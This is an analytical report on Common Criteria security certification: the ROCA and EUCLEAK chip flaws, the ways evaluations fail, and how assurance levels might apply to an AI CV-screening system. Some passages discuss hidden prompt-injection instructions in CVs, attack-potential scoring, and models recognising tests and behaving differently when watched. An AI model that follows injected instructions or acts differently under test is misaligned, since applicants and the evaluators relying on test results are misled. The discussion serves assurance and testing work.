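Products with a higher EAL therefore had about as many known flaws as those with a lower EAL, but the flaws were somewhat less severe. Janovsky and colleagues overstate the severity correlations by calling them strong, since a correlation of −0.28 means that the level accounts for about 8% of the variation in severity ranks. Only products with a known flaw have a severity score, so the severity result rests on at most 362 certificates, although the EAL analysis included 2,927.

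Products evaluated on how their vendors fix flaws had slightly more known flaws, and slightly more severe ones. This may be chance, but vendors with a good procedure for handling reports may also disclose more flaws, in which case a count of public flaws partly measures how openly vendors disclose them.

### Why the correlation may not reflect the evaluation

The correlations do not adjust for the type of product. Products with a narrow function reach high levels more easily and probably also offer fewer opportunities for a serious flaw, so the severity result could appear even if deeper evaluation achieved nothing. Popularity also matters, because researchers study popular products more and so find more flaws in them. Wrong matches, however, add noise, which tends to hide a real effect.

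The program also counted flaws anywhere in a product, including parts that no laboratory had examined. Janovsky and colleagues defend this as what buyers would expect, and give the example of a certified network camera. The laboratory evaluated the camera on the assumption that attackers could not connect a device to the local network, so it probably never tested the network interface. The study would still count a flaw there against the camera's assurance level, although the evaluation supported no claim about the interface's security.

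The most important gap is in the data on smart cards, which make up much of the upper end of the assurance scale. Their makers rarely report flaws to the public database, where the program found only two distinct flaws affecting 23 certificates. The correlations exclude smart cards, so they provide little evidence about the products that laboratories examine most deeply. The best evidence about those products comes from individual failures.

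### ROCA: about five years at EAL5+

In January 2017, Nemec, Sys and colleagues discovered a flaw in a software library from the chip maker Infineon (*ROCA*, 2017). The library generated encryption keys for identity cards, security tokens and the security chips in laptops. For common key lengths, an attacker could calculate the secret half of a key from its public half without touching the device. The flaw had been present since at least 2012 in devices certified at EAL5+. The researchers confirmed about 760,000 weak keys and thought the true number could be hundreds of times higher.

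According to Infineon's *Background Information on software update of RSA key generation function*, Germany's cybersecurity authority had certified the function as part of the library, and nobody discovered a mathematical weakness during the certification. One affected product, a security chip for PCs, was certified at EAL4, so the same flaw went undetected in evaluations at different levels.

The design seems never to have had a public review. *Reconstructing ROCA* (Bernstein and Lange, 2017) quotes the discoverers' complaint that certification "rewards" secrecy. An attack that needs closely guarded knowledge gets a higher score, so a secret design can make the same weakness look harder to exploit. Secrecy may delay some attackers, but it also keeps away independent experts who could have found the flaw before millions of chips were in use. It gave little protection once the discoverers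 had announced the flaw. Working part-time, Bernstein and Lange had a working attack within a week, before the full paper appeared.

The certificates did not make it easy to find out who was affected. Janovsky and colleagues linked 16 certificates directly to the flaw and found 119 more that referred to those 16, though some of the products covered by the 119 may not have used the faulty function. In June 2017 an incident report to EU members named two vulnerable products. Estonia's identity card used a different certified chip with the same library, and the Estonian government learned of the problem only in early September, shortly before local elections with online voting.

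### EUCLEAK: 14 years and about 80 evaluations

Another flaw in Infineon's cryptographic library lasted much longer. In *EUCLEAK*, Roche (2024) estimates that it went unnoticed for 14 years and through about 80 evaluations. He lists 77 certification reports for the affected chip families, the earliest from 2010, and 27 reports on smaller changes. He describes the evaluations as being at the highest level, although some used AVA_VAN.4, the second-highest level of vulnerability analysis.

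This attack is harder than ROCA. The attacker needs expensive equipment, considerable skill, and a few minutes with the device, which has to be opened. NinjaLab, Roche's company, therefore still considers it safer to log in with an affected security key than without one. But these chips are meant to protect the secrets stored on them even when an attacker is holding the device. heise online's *EUCLEAK* reports that the German authority issued new certificates for three security chips with repaired software, and had found that the German identity card was not vulnerable.

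Repeated certification added much less assurance than the number of reports, 77, suggests. If each evaluation had independently had a 10% chance of finding the flaw, the chance that all of them would miss it would be about 0.03% (0.9 to the power of 77). With a 1% chance each, it would be 46%. So either each evaluation had a very small chance of finding the flaw, or later evaluations largely relied on earlier ones, which is plausible for a library that changes little.

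ROCA and EUCLEAK show that a product can pass evaluation at EAL5+ and still have a flaw that a small team of outsiders can find and exploit. They do not show how often high-level evaluations fail, because both cases are famous for being serious and both concern the same manufacturer.

### Nine ways an evaluation can go wrong

Patel (2026), in *SoK*, looks at failures from inside the laboratory and sorts them into nine classes.

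| Class | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| **Scope** | The evaluation includes parts the vendor cannot document, or leaves out parts that customers rely on |
| **Profile conformance** | The product lacks something its Protection Profile requires, such as local storage for logs |
| **Requirement coverage** | The product does not do what its Security Target claims, for example because it offers nine encryption options instead of twelve |
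| **Evidence** | Documents or test records are too weak to support a verdict |
| **Cryptography** | The vendor cannot show that bought-in components generate good random numbers or really delete keys |
| **Test coverage** | Testers examine some functions less because they are hard to reach, and the certificate does not show this |
| **Vulnerability analysis** | Buyers mistake a limited search for a determined attack |
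| **Guidance** | The vendor's instructions do not lead to the configuration that the laboratory tested |
| **Drift after certification** | The product and its settings change, but the certificate does not |

Patel evaluated network and server products at one American laboratory between 2019 and 2021, and the paper draws on that experience, public documents and earlier research. Patel makes no claims about how often each failure occurs. A different evaluator, especially one who worked on smart cards, might have listed different failures.

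Vendors can prevent most of these failures with better preparation, such as running the published tests on their own product first. Patel attributes only two classes, vulnerability analysis and drift, to the evaluation model itself.

### A limited search for unknown flaws

Functional tests can follow a script. For example, a tester offers the product one encryption option at a time and checks that it accepts exactly those listed in the Security Target. An evaluator can't follow a script to find a flaw that nobody knows about, so the methodology can only prescribe a process of searching public sources, forming hypotheses and testing them. The result depends on the evaluator's skill, curiosity and remaining time.

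In the American system based on Protection Profiles, the vulnerability analysis assumes an attacker with only basic attack potential. The laboratory mainly searches for published flaws and tests whether they apply to the product, though buyers may imagine specialists spending weeks trying to break in. The laboratory can miss a published flaw if the vendor has not disclosed which software libraries the product contains.

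Higher levels require a more thorough search for vulnerabilities and assume a stronger attacker, which should help. ROCA and EUCLEAK show that this search also has limits, because attackers can keep looking after a laboratory has stopped. Vulnerability analysis is the class furthest from Patel's laboratory work, so this part of the argument relies mostly on such published cases.

### Drift after certification

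When a vendor releases a security update, customers have to choose between the patched version and the certified one. Schemes have a faster procedure for minor changes, but Patel argues that attackers still move faster.

A product's settings also change over time. An administrator might enable an old encryption option for one customer, or forget to switch off a troubleshooting setting. Each change may be reasonable, but the product is no longer in the configuration that the laboratory tested, and its owner gets no warning. Patel suggests a command that reports whether the product is still in its certified configuration. This would show the owner that the settings had changed, but it would not update the certificate.

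Janovsky and colleagues found some support for this concern. They read 25 certificate updates for products in which flaws had become public after certification. One update included an instruction to keep a vulnerable feature switched off. Another, three years after certification, fixed three flaws that had been public before the product was first certified. Several included a claim that a flaw was outside the scope of the evaluation, but the reasons appeared only in a confidential report.

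### The economic criticism

Economists of security doubt that better procedures would be enough. Anderson and Fuloria, in *Certification and evaluation*, warned in 2009 that certification can easily become "security theatre", which reassures customers or regulators without improving security much. Vendors know far more about their products than buyers do, and certification is supposed to close this gap. But the vendor chooses and pays the laboratory, and buyers cannot easily tell a careful evaluation from a lenient one. A vendor that only needs the certificate therefore has little reason to pay for a more careful evaluation. If the evaluation misses a flaw, much of the damage falls on customers, who had no say in how thorough the evaluation was.

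Murdoch, Bond and Anderson (2012) extended this criticism to banking in *How Certification Systems Fail*. Their best-known example is a certified PIN-entry device, the terminal on which shoppers type their card PIN. In Patel's retelling, an attacker could defeat it by cutting a small hole in the casing and hooking a paperclip onto an internal communication line. The people who relied on the device could not see the certification report, so they could not check what the laboratory had tried.

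The paperclip attack damages the evaluators' reputation more than EUCLEAK does, because it required neither advanced mathematics nor expensive equipment. But it doesn't prove that the laboratory was lenient to please a client, since an honest evaluator can overlook a simple attack.

Moore's *Economics* lecture slides call the search for a convenient laboratory "test-shopping". They also describe a study of seals that websites display to appear trustworthy. Of the sites with a seal from the company TRUSTe, 5.4% distributed spam or malicious software, compared with 2.5% of all sites. Untrustworthy sites may have had more to gain from a seal that was easy to get. Common Criteria certificates are much harder to get, so the same effect should be weaker for them.

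Nobody appears to have measured how much the choice of laboratory affects Common Criteria results. The Gujarat trial gives reason for concern, because auditors there reported far more accurately once the plants no longer chose and paid them. Under the Common Criteria, a certification body reviews every evaluation, a safeguard the old Gujarat system lacked. But a reviewer who mainly reads the laboratory's report will more easily notice a badly documented test than an attack the laboratory didn't consider.

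### What evaluation does achieve

The record of failures is one-sided, because flaws that laboratories find before certification seldom become public. Patel describes problems that tests are designed to catch, such as a device that accepts an outdated protocol it claims to reject or trusts an invalid security certificate. A laboratory that knows which components a product contains also reliably finds their published flaws. These are modest achievements, but attackers use published flaws too, so customers are better protected when a vendor has to fix them to get a certificate.

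Even Roche relied on the evaluators to verify the repair. Infineon offered NinjaLab a repaired chip to check, but NinjaLab declined because this would have been hard to do without the source code, which the evaluation laboratory can access. That access gives evaluators an advantage over outside researchers, although the same kind of access had not been enough to find the flaw.

Evaluation also forces vendors to document their products, which helps after someone discovers a flaw. Roche used public certification documents to work out which Infineon chips were related. In another case, the people who found a flaw in a security chip had identified one affected certificate, and Janovsky and colleagues used such documents to identify six. These benefits depend on publication, but laboratories keep many of their methods and results confidential.

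### Cost and duration

Janovsky and colleagues say an evaluation takes months or even years and costs hundreds of thousands of dollars or more. Patel's similar figures come from the same study, so they are not independent confirmation. Neither source breaks the cost down by level or separates the laboratory's fees from the vendor's own work.

A vendor therefore cannot use these figures to judge whether moving from EAL4 to EAL5 is worth the money. The benefit is just as uncertain, since the correlations do not show how many serious flaws the extra work prevents. A vendor can still avoid some of the cost by comparing its product with the Protection Profile in advance. Patel estimates that this takes one engineer about a week, whereas discovering a missing function during the evaluation can mean waiting for a new version of the product.

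## Which parts of an assurance level carry over to AI systems

For an Evaluation Assurance Level, a laboratory examines the product's boundary, claims, design, tests and weaknesses, how the vendor works, and which version is on sale. Some of these examinations work on an AI system with little change, but others depend on documents that nobody can write for a learned model. The CV-screening system is a good test case because it combines ordinary software that the firm wrote with a language model that it rents.

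At least one AI product already has a Common Criteria certificate. In April 2022 the Dutch scheme certified MindSpore 1.2, Huawei's software for building neural networks, at EAL2 with an added component on reporting flaws (Brown, Slegers and Ton, *Certification Report MindSpore 1.2*, 2022). The certification documents show how a vendor and a laboratory dealt with several of the difficulties below.

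### The boundary around a rented model

The laboratory needs access to everything inside the Target of Evaluation. The CV-screening firm can hand over its instructions, scoring scheme, web page and filter for invisible text, but not the model.

The firm could leave the model outside the boundary and state an assumption that the model scores CVs properly. Vendors of ordinary products do something similar. In Patel's example, a vendor declares that a customer's company directory will check passwords, which turns a security function into an assumption that no laboratory tests. One such assumption may be reasonable, but enough of them leave the evaluation with little of importance to test. For the CV-screening system, a single assumption would have that effect, because the model does most of the ranking.

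Huawei's *MindSpore 1.2 Security Target* (2022), for example, limits the evaluation to two functions. One creates manipulated pictures to fool an image-recognition model, and the other hardens a model against such pictures. Ordinary training and ordinary use of a trained model are out of scope, and the document states that individual models are not the focus. Someone who buys a face-recognition product built with MindSpore therefore learns nothing about that product's model from the certificate.

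A better boundary for the CV-screening system would include the model, which the laboratory would test only from outside, much as it can at EAL1. The examination would be shallower than at EAL4, but it would cover the part that affects applicants.

### Claims about a function that nobody wrote down

A requirement for an encrypted USB drive, such as erasing the key after ten wrong PINs, covers every case because each PIN is either right or wrong. Protection Profiles depend on this complete coverage, since testers work through lists of options one by one. Patel points out that the method fails for a learned component, because its behaviour is learned from data and people can't specify its typical failures before discovering them. Patel also thinks it is unclear what a security requirement for a classifier should state.

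The language model's developer adjusted billions of numbers, called weights, until the outputs fitted the training examples. The model's treatment of career gaps is a by-product of that process, not a rule that an engineer wrote. The CV-screening firm can still specify that a gap must not change a score by more than one point in a hundred. But this requirement covers every possible CV, and just twenty yes-or-no features produce more than a million kinds. A gap might matter only for some of these, such as the CVs of older applicants in sales jobs who also changed careers.

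The firm could instead claim a failure rate for a defined population. As Tamponi and colleagues recommend for robustness, the claim should name both what stays stable and under which change. For example:

*In CVs like those submitted for office jobs last year, adding a career gap of up to two years changes the score by more than one point in fewer than one CV in 10,000.*

A laboratory can check this, and a reader can see that it does not cover nurses or gaps of three years.

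The Common Criteria have allowed claims of this type before. BIO-iTC's *Evaluation Activities for collaborative PP-Module for Biometric enrolment and verification* (2020), written by an international group of companies, laboratories and agencies, sets rules for evaluating fingerprint and face unlocking. It requires the measured error rates to be no higher than the claimed ones. But the check is shallow, because the evaluator relies solely on the developer's performance report for the error rates, and the developer may skip the usual statistical methods. The group justifies this by assuming that people will not use the feature for security-sensitive services and that the device limits repeated attempts. Neither assumption would justify a similarly shallow check of a recruitment system.

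Huawei defined its own class of AI requirements for MindSpore, with claims about particular networks and sets of pictures. In one case, an attack that made tiny changes to each picture cut a network's accuracy from 95% to zero. After hardening, the network classified 43.55% of the manipulated pictures correctly. The pass mark was 34.84%, 80% of that result, so a hardened network could get almost two in three manipulated pictures wrong and still pass. Hardening also reduced accuracy on normal pictures from 95% to 83%. The claim is precise and anyone can repeat the test, but because the pass mark was derived from the product's own result, passing mainly shows that the result is repeatable.

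### Why code and weights are poor design evidence

Design evidence lets a laboratory compare what a product should do with how it does it. For example, an evaluator of the USB drive can check the code that counts wrong PINs against the specification's rule on them.

The source code that runs a neural network is much less informative. It mostly multiplies and adds numbers, and it would be the same for a model that treats parents fairly and one that does not, because the difference is in the weights. In one sense the weights are complete evidence, since anyone who has them can run the model and see what it does with a given CV. But they only produce the model's actual behaviour and don't specify what was intended, so the evaluator has nothing to compare them with. No line reads "subtract eight points for a gap", and a single weight usually affects how the model handles many kinds of text, so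 the evaluator also has no particular place to look.

Training data are not a good substitute. NIST's *Outline* (2025), the plan for its preliminary standard on AI testing, notes that the data may be unavailable or too large to review, and that training examples can interact in ways that are hard to reason about. The CV-screening firm has neither the weights nor the data.

A firm can move some claims about an AI system into code that a laboratory can read. Suppose the firm removes employment dates from all CVs before the model receives them. An evaluator can then check the claim "The model receives no employment dates" by examining a short, ordinary program. A phrase such as "returning to work after raising two children" could still reveal an employment gap, and the model would lose useful information about experience. But the remaining claim about the model would be narrower, and it would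 be easier to see what testing has to cover.

### What interpretability and formal methods can show

Interpretability research studies how models produce their outputs. Researchers can sometimes find a pattern of activity inside a model that responds to a concept, then strengthen or suppress it and see how the output changes. If they found one that responded to career gaps and lowered the score, the laboratory would have good evidence of a problem and would know which CVs to test. Failing to find one would be much weaker evidence that there is no problem, because the model might process gaps in a way the researchers did not look for.

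This falls well short of design evidence at the higher EALs. Bisconti and Galisai wrote in February 2026 that many AI systems have no mechanistic explanation that people accept as engineering proof of safety. They would rely on tests, statistics and an assurance case, a structured argument that links each claim to its evidence and that an assessor can challenge. Including a weak test in an assurance case does not make the test stronger. They add that standard templates for such arguments still need time and trials on many products.

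Formal methods could in principle supply proof, but according to NIST, formal verification of large models is "not generally achievable". One obstacle is the number of possible inputs. The firm's robustness test swaps neighbouring letters in five words of a CV. There are about 255 billion ways to choose five words from a 500-word CV, and a proof would have to cover all of them for that CV alone. Before proving many fairness claims, somebody would also have to define "equally qualified" in mathematical terms.

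Proofs remain useful for the ordinary software around the model. The firm could try to prove that its system never shows a ranking without first writing a log entry, whatever the model produces. EAL7 is realistic for narrow functions like this one.

### Functional testing: how far 30,000 clean trials go

In a Common Criteria evaluation, a tester usually needs to try a function only once or a few times, because ordinary software does the same thing under the same conditions. The tests check requirements one by one, and Patel notes that combinations of requirements can go untested. In a learned model, much of the trouble is likely to be in those combinations.

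Some testing techniques fit learned models better. The European standards body ETSI covers two of them in *Security Testing of AI*. In metamorphic testing, the tester changes an input in a way that should have a known effect on the output, as with two CVs that differ only in a career gap. In differential testing, the tester gives the same inputs to two systems, such as the old and new versions of a model, and looks for differences in their outputs. Neither technique requires the tester to know the correct score for a CV, which is usually unknown.

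The number of trials needed depends on the rate that the firm claims. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance that *n* independent trials all succeed is

(1 − *p*)^*n*

The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance is 5%. Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05), or about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so the bound is about 3/*n*.

| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
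|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 3,300 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 |

The firm's claim of fewer than one failure in 10,000 therefore needs about 30,000 trials without a failure. A system with a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 or more would fail at least once in about 95% of such tests. This doesn't mean there is a 95% chance that the claim is true.

A single failure raises the bound from 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*, so a test plan that allows one failure needs about 47,000 trials. The firm has to choose the plan in advance, because if it could repeat a failed test until it got a clean run, a bad system would eventually pass. Good systems can also fail the test. One with a true failure rate of 1 in 100,000 would still have a 26% chance of failing at least once in 30,000 trials.

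Random variation increases the number of scores the test needs. Suppose again that the score for the same CV varies with a standard deviation of two points. Averaging 100 scores per CV was enough to check one pair, but with 30,000 pairs, about 12 would exceed the one-point limit by chance even if gaps had no effect. With 200 scores per CV this would almost never happen, but the laboratory would need 12 million scores. Automated tests on that scale may be practical. Tests that need human judgement are less practical, because even 30,000 judgements of one minute each take 500 hours.

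### When the calculation breaks down

The 3/*n* rule rests on several assumptions:

- The trials are independent.
- The test CVs are a random sample of those the system will meet.
- The testers recognise every failure.
- The system does not change, and it behaves in use as it did in the test.

Trials can easily fail to be independent. If a laboratory produced 30,000 CVs by changing names and addresses in 300 templates, and failures depended on the template, it would have run only about 300 independent trials, and the bound would be 1 in 100.

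The second assumption fails when the inputs change. A clean result on office CVs gives no bound for nursing CVs, and applicants also change from year to year. The firm can draw new samples regularly and limit the claim to jobs it has sampled, but it cannot yet sample next year's applicants.

Testing a system on 30,000 honest CVs provides no evidence about how often it will fail under attack, because attackers choose their inputs. A failure rate of 1 in 10,000 may be tolerable among honest CVs, but an attacker who finds wording that causes a failure can use it every time. If others copy it, most of the CVs with that wording will cause a failure. Testing on 30,000 CVs with known hidden instructions wouldn't provide the missing evidence either, since an attacker may invent a new instruction.

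Failures are harder to recognise than they seem. Patel describes the same difficulty with ordinary products, which have to reject a bad input for the right reason. If the CV-screening system ignores a hidden instruction, the filter may have removed it, or the file may have failed to load. The result looks the same, but a file that failed to load is no evidence that the system would resist the next attack. The firm can help distinguish the two cases by logging the text that reached the model.

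The last assumption is the hardest to check. NIST warns that a component that works well in one evaluation context may perform differently in deployment, where people interact with it differently. Laboratory CVs may be neater than real ones, or all come from the same software. Suppose a model treats such CVs fairly but penalises 5% of real ones for career gaps. It would complete all 30,000 trials without a failure, and the calculation would support a failure rate below 1 in 10,000, although the real rate was 500 times that limit.

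A model can behave differently in a test without intending to deceive. But the difference may not be an accident of formatting, because language models sometimes write in their reasoning that a task looks like a test. Volkswagen's engineers had to program their cars to recognise the emissions test, whereas a model could learn to recognise tests in training without anyone programming it to, and no one would find this by reading the code.

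The laboratory can make its tests harder to recognise by taking real CVs, with permission, changing only the career gap and mixing the copies into the normal flow of applications. It could also train a simple program to tell test CVs from real ones. If the program succeeds, the model might too, and the test needs improvement. If it fails, that is some reassurance, but the model may detect differences the program missed. No existing method can rule out a difference in the model's behaviour that appears only in situations the testers cannot imitate.

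### Vulnerability analysis: scoring a manipulated CV

Even the first step, searching public sources for possible weaknesses, is difficult for AI. The proposal for ISO/IEC 25959, *Application of attack potential to deep learning-based technology*, counts about 2,750 research papers from 2022 to 2024 with "adversarial attacks" in the title, compared with 57 for "buffer overflow", a classic software flaw. Many of the 2,750 would be irrelevant to a given product, but someone has to go through them to find out which.

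An evaluator can still apply the five factors of attack potential to a CV with a hidden instruction. The points below come from the standard table, but the judgements are illustrative. The first attacker experiments by hand, the second uses a program that writes and tries new wordings overnight, and the third downloads a published method.

| Factor | By hand | Automated | Published |
|---|---|---|---|
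| Time | Three weeks: 4 | Less than a day: 0 | Minutes: 0 |
| Expertise | Proficient: 3 | Proficient: 3 | Layperson: 0 |
| Knowledge of the system | Public: 0 | Public: 0 | Public: 0 |
| Access | A recruiter's trial account, which the firm may close: 4 | The same: 4 | None needed before applying: 0 |
| Equipment | Ordinary computer: 0 | Ordinary computer: 0 | Ordinary computer: 0 |
| **Total** | **11** | **7** | **0** |

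With 11 points, the attack would not prevent a certificate at EAL2 or EAL3, but it would at EAL4. With 7 points or none, the system would fail at every level. The system is the same in all three columns, but automation removes most of the time the attack takes, and publication also removes the need for expertise and experimentation. *Vulnerabilities of Connectionist AI Applications* (2020) makes the general point that the effort an attack takes depends on how far the attacker can automate it and whether it requires physical presence. Attacks on a CV-screening system don't require physical presence, so they are easy to repeat.

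The same happened to the encrypted drive, but the problem is probably worse for AI systems because one wording may work on many products that use the same underlying model, and language models can themselves write new variants. The firm can block a published wording, but this raises the score again only to the level that reflects the effort of finding another. An attack-potential score for an AI system should therefore carry a date, and a newly published attack should be a reason to recalculate it.

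The five factors also omit the chance that an attack succeeds. If a hidden instruction works one time in twenty and the attempts are independent, an applicant who sends it to 50 employers has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.95^50). An evaluator would have to decide what success rate counts as exploiting the system and how many attempts to assume.

ISO/IEC propose to adapt the factors for image recognition. "Knowledge" would distinguish black-box attackers, who see only inputs and outputs, from white-box attackers, who know the model and its defences. The table would also include computing time, the number of queries and how easily a person would notice the manipulation. For low-risk products, laboratories would concentrate on attackers with little knowledge. For products such as an automated checkout, they would try attacks that work in the physical world, like a sticker that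 makes an expensive drink look like a cheap one. For self-driving cars, they would assume that the attacker knows everything, including the training data.

Much of this would also suit text, although the table is primarily for images. A recruiter could easily notice a sentence ordering the system to rate the candidate as excellent, but would struggle to notice it in white text on a white background. In June 2026 ISO listed the project as under development and at the stage of circulating comments. *Evaluation of AI-Based Technology* (2026), a talk at the International Common Criteria Conference that October, was to report that the editors were developing attack scenarios, with attention to language models and AI agents. Validating the scores on a model product was only a possible future project, so the first version of the table will rest largely on expert judgement.

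In the meantime, a laboratory can follow the example of the MindSpore evaluation. The evaluators used other AI software to create manipulated pictures and tried them on models that MindSpore had hardened. In six weeks of testing, they found no exploitable vulnerability. A laboratory could similarly develop hidden instructions on other language models and try them on the CV-screening system, without access to the developer's weights.

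### Life-cycle control and the supplier's share of it

The requirements for a vendor's change and version control carry over most easily. The CV-screening firm's instructions and scoring scheme are text files, so the firm can put them under version control, restrict who may edit them and require a second person to approve each change. An evaluator can check this by established methods, and the firm could reuse much of its ISO/IEC 42001 documentation.

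For the model, the equivalent controls would cover the training data, access to the weights and the approval of new versions. If anyone operates these controls, it is the AI developer. NIST describes the resulting split in knowledge, in which a developer understands its model but may not know how resellers and users will apply it, while the user knows the requirements but lacks the technical insight.

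Makers of ordinary security products often buy in their cryptography and have a similar problem. Patel describes certificates that cover a software library but not the key size the vendor uses, or that predate the latest patch. An evaluation of a language model could similarly fail to cover the CV-screening system. The developer may have tested the model with general questions, while the firm adds its own instructions and feeds it CVs. The developer may also have tested the previous version. The firm can use the developer's results to decide what to test, but it still needs results for the combined system.

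Repairing an AI system also differs from repairing ordinary software. A programmer can often fix a flaw in ordinary software by changing a few lines and testing what depends on them. Retraining a model to stop it penalising career gaps, however, may also change how it treats people with foreign degrees. After retraining, the firm should repeat all its tests, including those for problems that nobody reported.

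### A certificate for a version that lasts two weeks

Ordinary products gradually change after certification, but the CV-screening system would already have changed by the time it was certified. During a six-month evaluation, the firm would revise its scoring 13 times and the developer would replace the model twice.

Because attacks evolve, Brown and colleagues tell MindSpore's customers to decide how soon they need a reassessment. The sec-certs database lists the certificate as valid until April 2027, five years after it was issued. MindSpore's Security Target assumes that developers will not retrain a model while it is in use, which would be false for a system that somebody else updates every three months.

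Patel sees two possible ways to certify software that changes constantly. A scheme could certify the process that produces new versions and examine a sample of them, or it could certify a small stable core and accept changes around it. Either would make a certificate mean less than it does now, and no scheme has a workable version of either. Certifying a stable core would suit the CV-screening system badly, because its core is the model, which changes outside the firm's control. Certifying the process is more promising, but it would make the certificate more like one for a management system.

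Bisconti and Galisai recommend deciding in advance which changes trigger a new evaluation, and updating the assurance case whenever somebody retrains a model or changes its data. For the CV-screening firm, such a rule might look like this:

| Change | What follows |
|---|---|
| New scoring or instructions | 3,000 new matched pairs and all known hidden instructions |
| New underlying model | 30,000 new pairs, a comparison with the old model and a fresh search for weaknesses |
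| Newly published attack | A test of the attack and a new attack-potential score |
| New kind of job, such as nursing | A new claim, a new sample and a return to the laboratory |

This keeps the cost of small changes down, but small tests support only weak claims. If all 26 fortnightly tests in a year were clean, the firm would have 78,000 clean trials and could claim an average failure rate below 1 in 26,000 across all the versions. For any single version, it could claim only a rate below 1 in 1,000. A version with a failure rate of 1 in 3,000 would have a 37% chance of passing its own test, and applicants would then be subject to it for two weeks.

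The rule also depends on the firm knowing something has changed. In case the developer gives no notice, the firm could send the same few hundred CVs to the model every day and check whether the average scores shift.

Research on keeping evidence current has only begun. Patel cites as early work a 2025 preprint by Lopez-Flores and Muñoz on maintaining certification evidence for learning systems that change continuously. It is still an open question what to claim about such a system and how to check that claim.

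### Protection Profiles and official criteria for AI

There appears to be no official Protection Profile for AI systems in general yet, although the rules for biometric unlocking cover a related field. Huawei did not claim conformance to any profile.

One protection profile is in preparation outside the official process. ICCC's *Agnostic AI Protection Profile in the Era of the EU AI Act* (2026), the abstract of another conference talk, describes a modular profile for systems based on machine learning. The profile's developers propose that the laboratory use vulnerability analysis and traditional penetration testing to see whether it can reach the AI-specific assets defined in prEN 18282, a draft European standard on AI cybersecurity. The laboratory would not attack the model itself.

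This approach is attractive because laboratories already know how to do it. It could show, for example, whether an outsider can change the CV-screening firm's instructions. But a system that is well protected against intruders can still follow an instruction hidden in a CV, or give parents lower scores without any attack. The abstract's claim that this approach can serve as a solid cybersecurity evaluation is plausible for the system around the model, but less plausible for manipulated inputs.

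ISO/IEC 26160 is the official project with the widest scope. ISO/IEC describe it as a set of AI-specific notes on the Common Criteria's assurance requirements and on the evaluators' work units. The project is also considering a class of security requirements for AI. A working group had prepared a draft by June 2026. If the project succeeds, vendors would no longer need to write their own class of requirements as Huawei did, and two laboratories would be more likely to examine a learned model in the same way. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) is already a published source of requirements, but a laboratory would still need an agreed method for checking them.

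### Sorting the parts

The table applies to the learned model and its use in the CV-screening system. For the firm's ordinary software, such as the log and the text filter, all the parts work much as they do for any other product.

| Part | Verdict | What the CV-screening system would need |
|---|---|---|
| **Boundary** | Usable | The rented model inside the boundary, as a sealed component |
| **Life-cycle control** | Usable | The same discipline for instructions and scoring as for source code, and a record of the model version |
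| **Claim** | Usable after change | A failure rate for a stated population, with a stated tolerance |
| **Functional testing** | Usable after change | Fresh random samples, large enough for the claimed rate |
| **Vulnerability analysis** | Usable after change | A scoring table for attacks on text, a rule on success rates and a date on every score |
| **Fixed version** | Usable after change | An agreed list of changes that trigger new tests, and notice from the AI developer |
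| **Design evidence for what the model has learned** | Lacking a method | Interpretability can suggest what to test, and ordinary code can take over some of the claims |
| **Evidence that the model behaves in use as it did under test** | Lacking a method | Altered copies of real CVs in the live system reduce the risk without removing it |

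## Assurance-level schemes proposed for AI

Several groups have designed or borrowed scales for grading assurance about AI. These scales differ in what an assessor examines, what increases from one level to the next, who chooses the level, and whether anyone has used the scale.

| Scheme | What the assessor examines | What rises with the level | Who chooses the level | Use so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
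| **AI Assurance Levels** | A company that develops leading AI models | Access, time and the ability to rule out deception | Unsettled, though the proposal recommends a minimum | A few earlier reviews roughly fit the lowest level |
| **CEDAR-42001** | The practices behind each ISO/IEC 42001 audit finding | The maturity of the practice | A rulebook, based on how much harm a failure could do | An invented company and one past accident |
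| **OWASP's AI security standard** | The security of an AI application | The number and difficulty of the requirements | The organisation, according to its risks | A public checklist, for which OWASP issues no certificates |
| **Limited and reasonable assurance** | A statement by an organisation, such as its accounts | The evidence behind the auditor's conclusion | The law, a contract or the client | Routine in financial auditing |

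Only the AI Assurance Levels and the two grades from financial auditing mainly measure how deeply somebody checked a claim.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

In January 2026 Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, and more than 30 co-authors proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of frontier AI companies. Level 1 roughly matches the limited outside testing done at the time, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*, while level 4 would give "treaty-grade" assurance. The proposal counts general-purpose systems as frontier AI if they are at most a year behind the state of the art, and focuses on companies that do not release their models' weights. In the CV-screening example, that could include the large AI developer but not the screening firm, which does not develop models.

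The auditors would verify the company's safety and security claims, and compare its systems and practices with its own policies, the law and industry standards. The audits would cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, theft or sabotage of models and data, and harms that emerge when people interact with AI, such as emotional dependence. They would not cover broad social changes, such as people losing skills because they rely on AI.

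| | AAL-1: limited | AAL-2: moderate | AAL-3: high | AAL-4: very high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Duration** | A few weeks to a few months | Months at least | Several years | Continuous |
| **Access to systems** | Several versions of a model, used from outside, with safety filters on or off | Some access to the model's internals, samples of training logs, records of computing use | All models including their weights, training data, detailed computing records | The same, with logs that reveal tampering |
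| **Access to the company** | Organisation chart, written statements, a few key staff | Safety documents, records of decisions and incidents, staff from several departments | Any process, decision or relevant employee | Full access for several independent teams, inspections at short notice |
| **Main methods** | Private tests for dangerous capabilities, limited attempts to defeat the safeguards | Repeating some of the company's tests, extensive attacks, checking that the audited model is the one in service | Automatic monitoring, review of major decisions as they happen | Verification built into the hardware, destructive tests of sample chips, rewards for whistleblowers |
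| **Can detect** | Dangerous capabilities that standard tests reveal, glaring gaps in documents | Negligence, selective reporting, gaps between policy and practice in the areas sampled | Most concealment, large undisclosed training runs | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs |
| **Can miss** | Capabilities that take skill to bring out, gaps between documents and practice, any deliberate concealment | Problems outside the sample, secret systems, sophisticated fraud | Extremely sophisticated deception, compromised monitoring or hardware | Completely new ways of evading detection, unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography |
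| **Estimated cost** | $300,000–600,000 | $1 million or more | Several million dollars a year | Several million dollars a year |
| **Readiness, as estimated in January 2026** | Ready | Early to mid-2026 | Possibly early 2027 | Possibly late 2027 |

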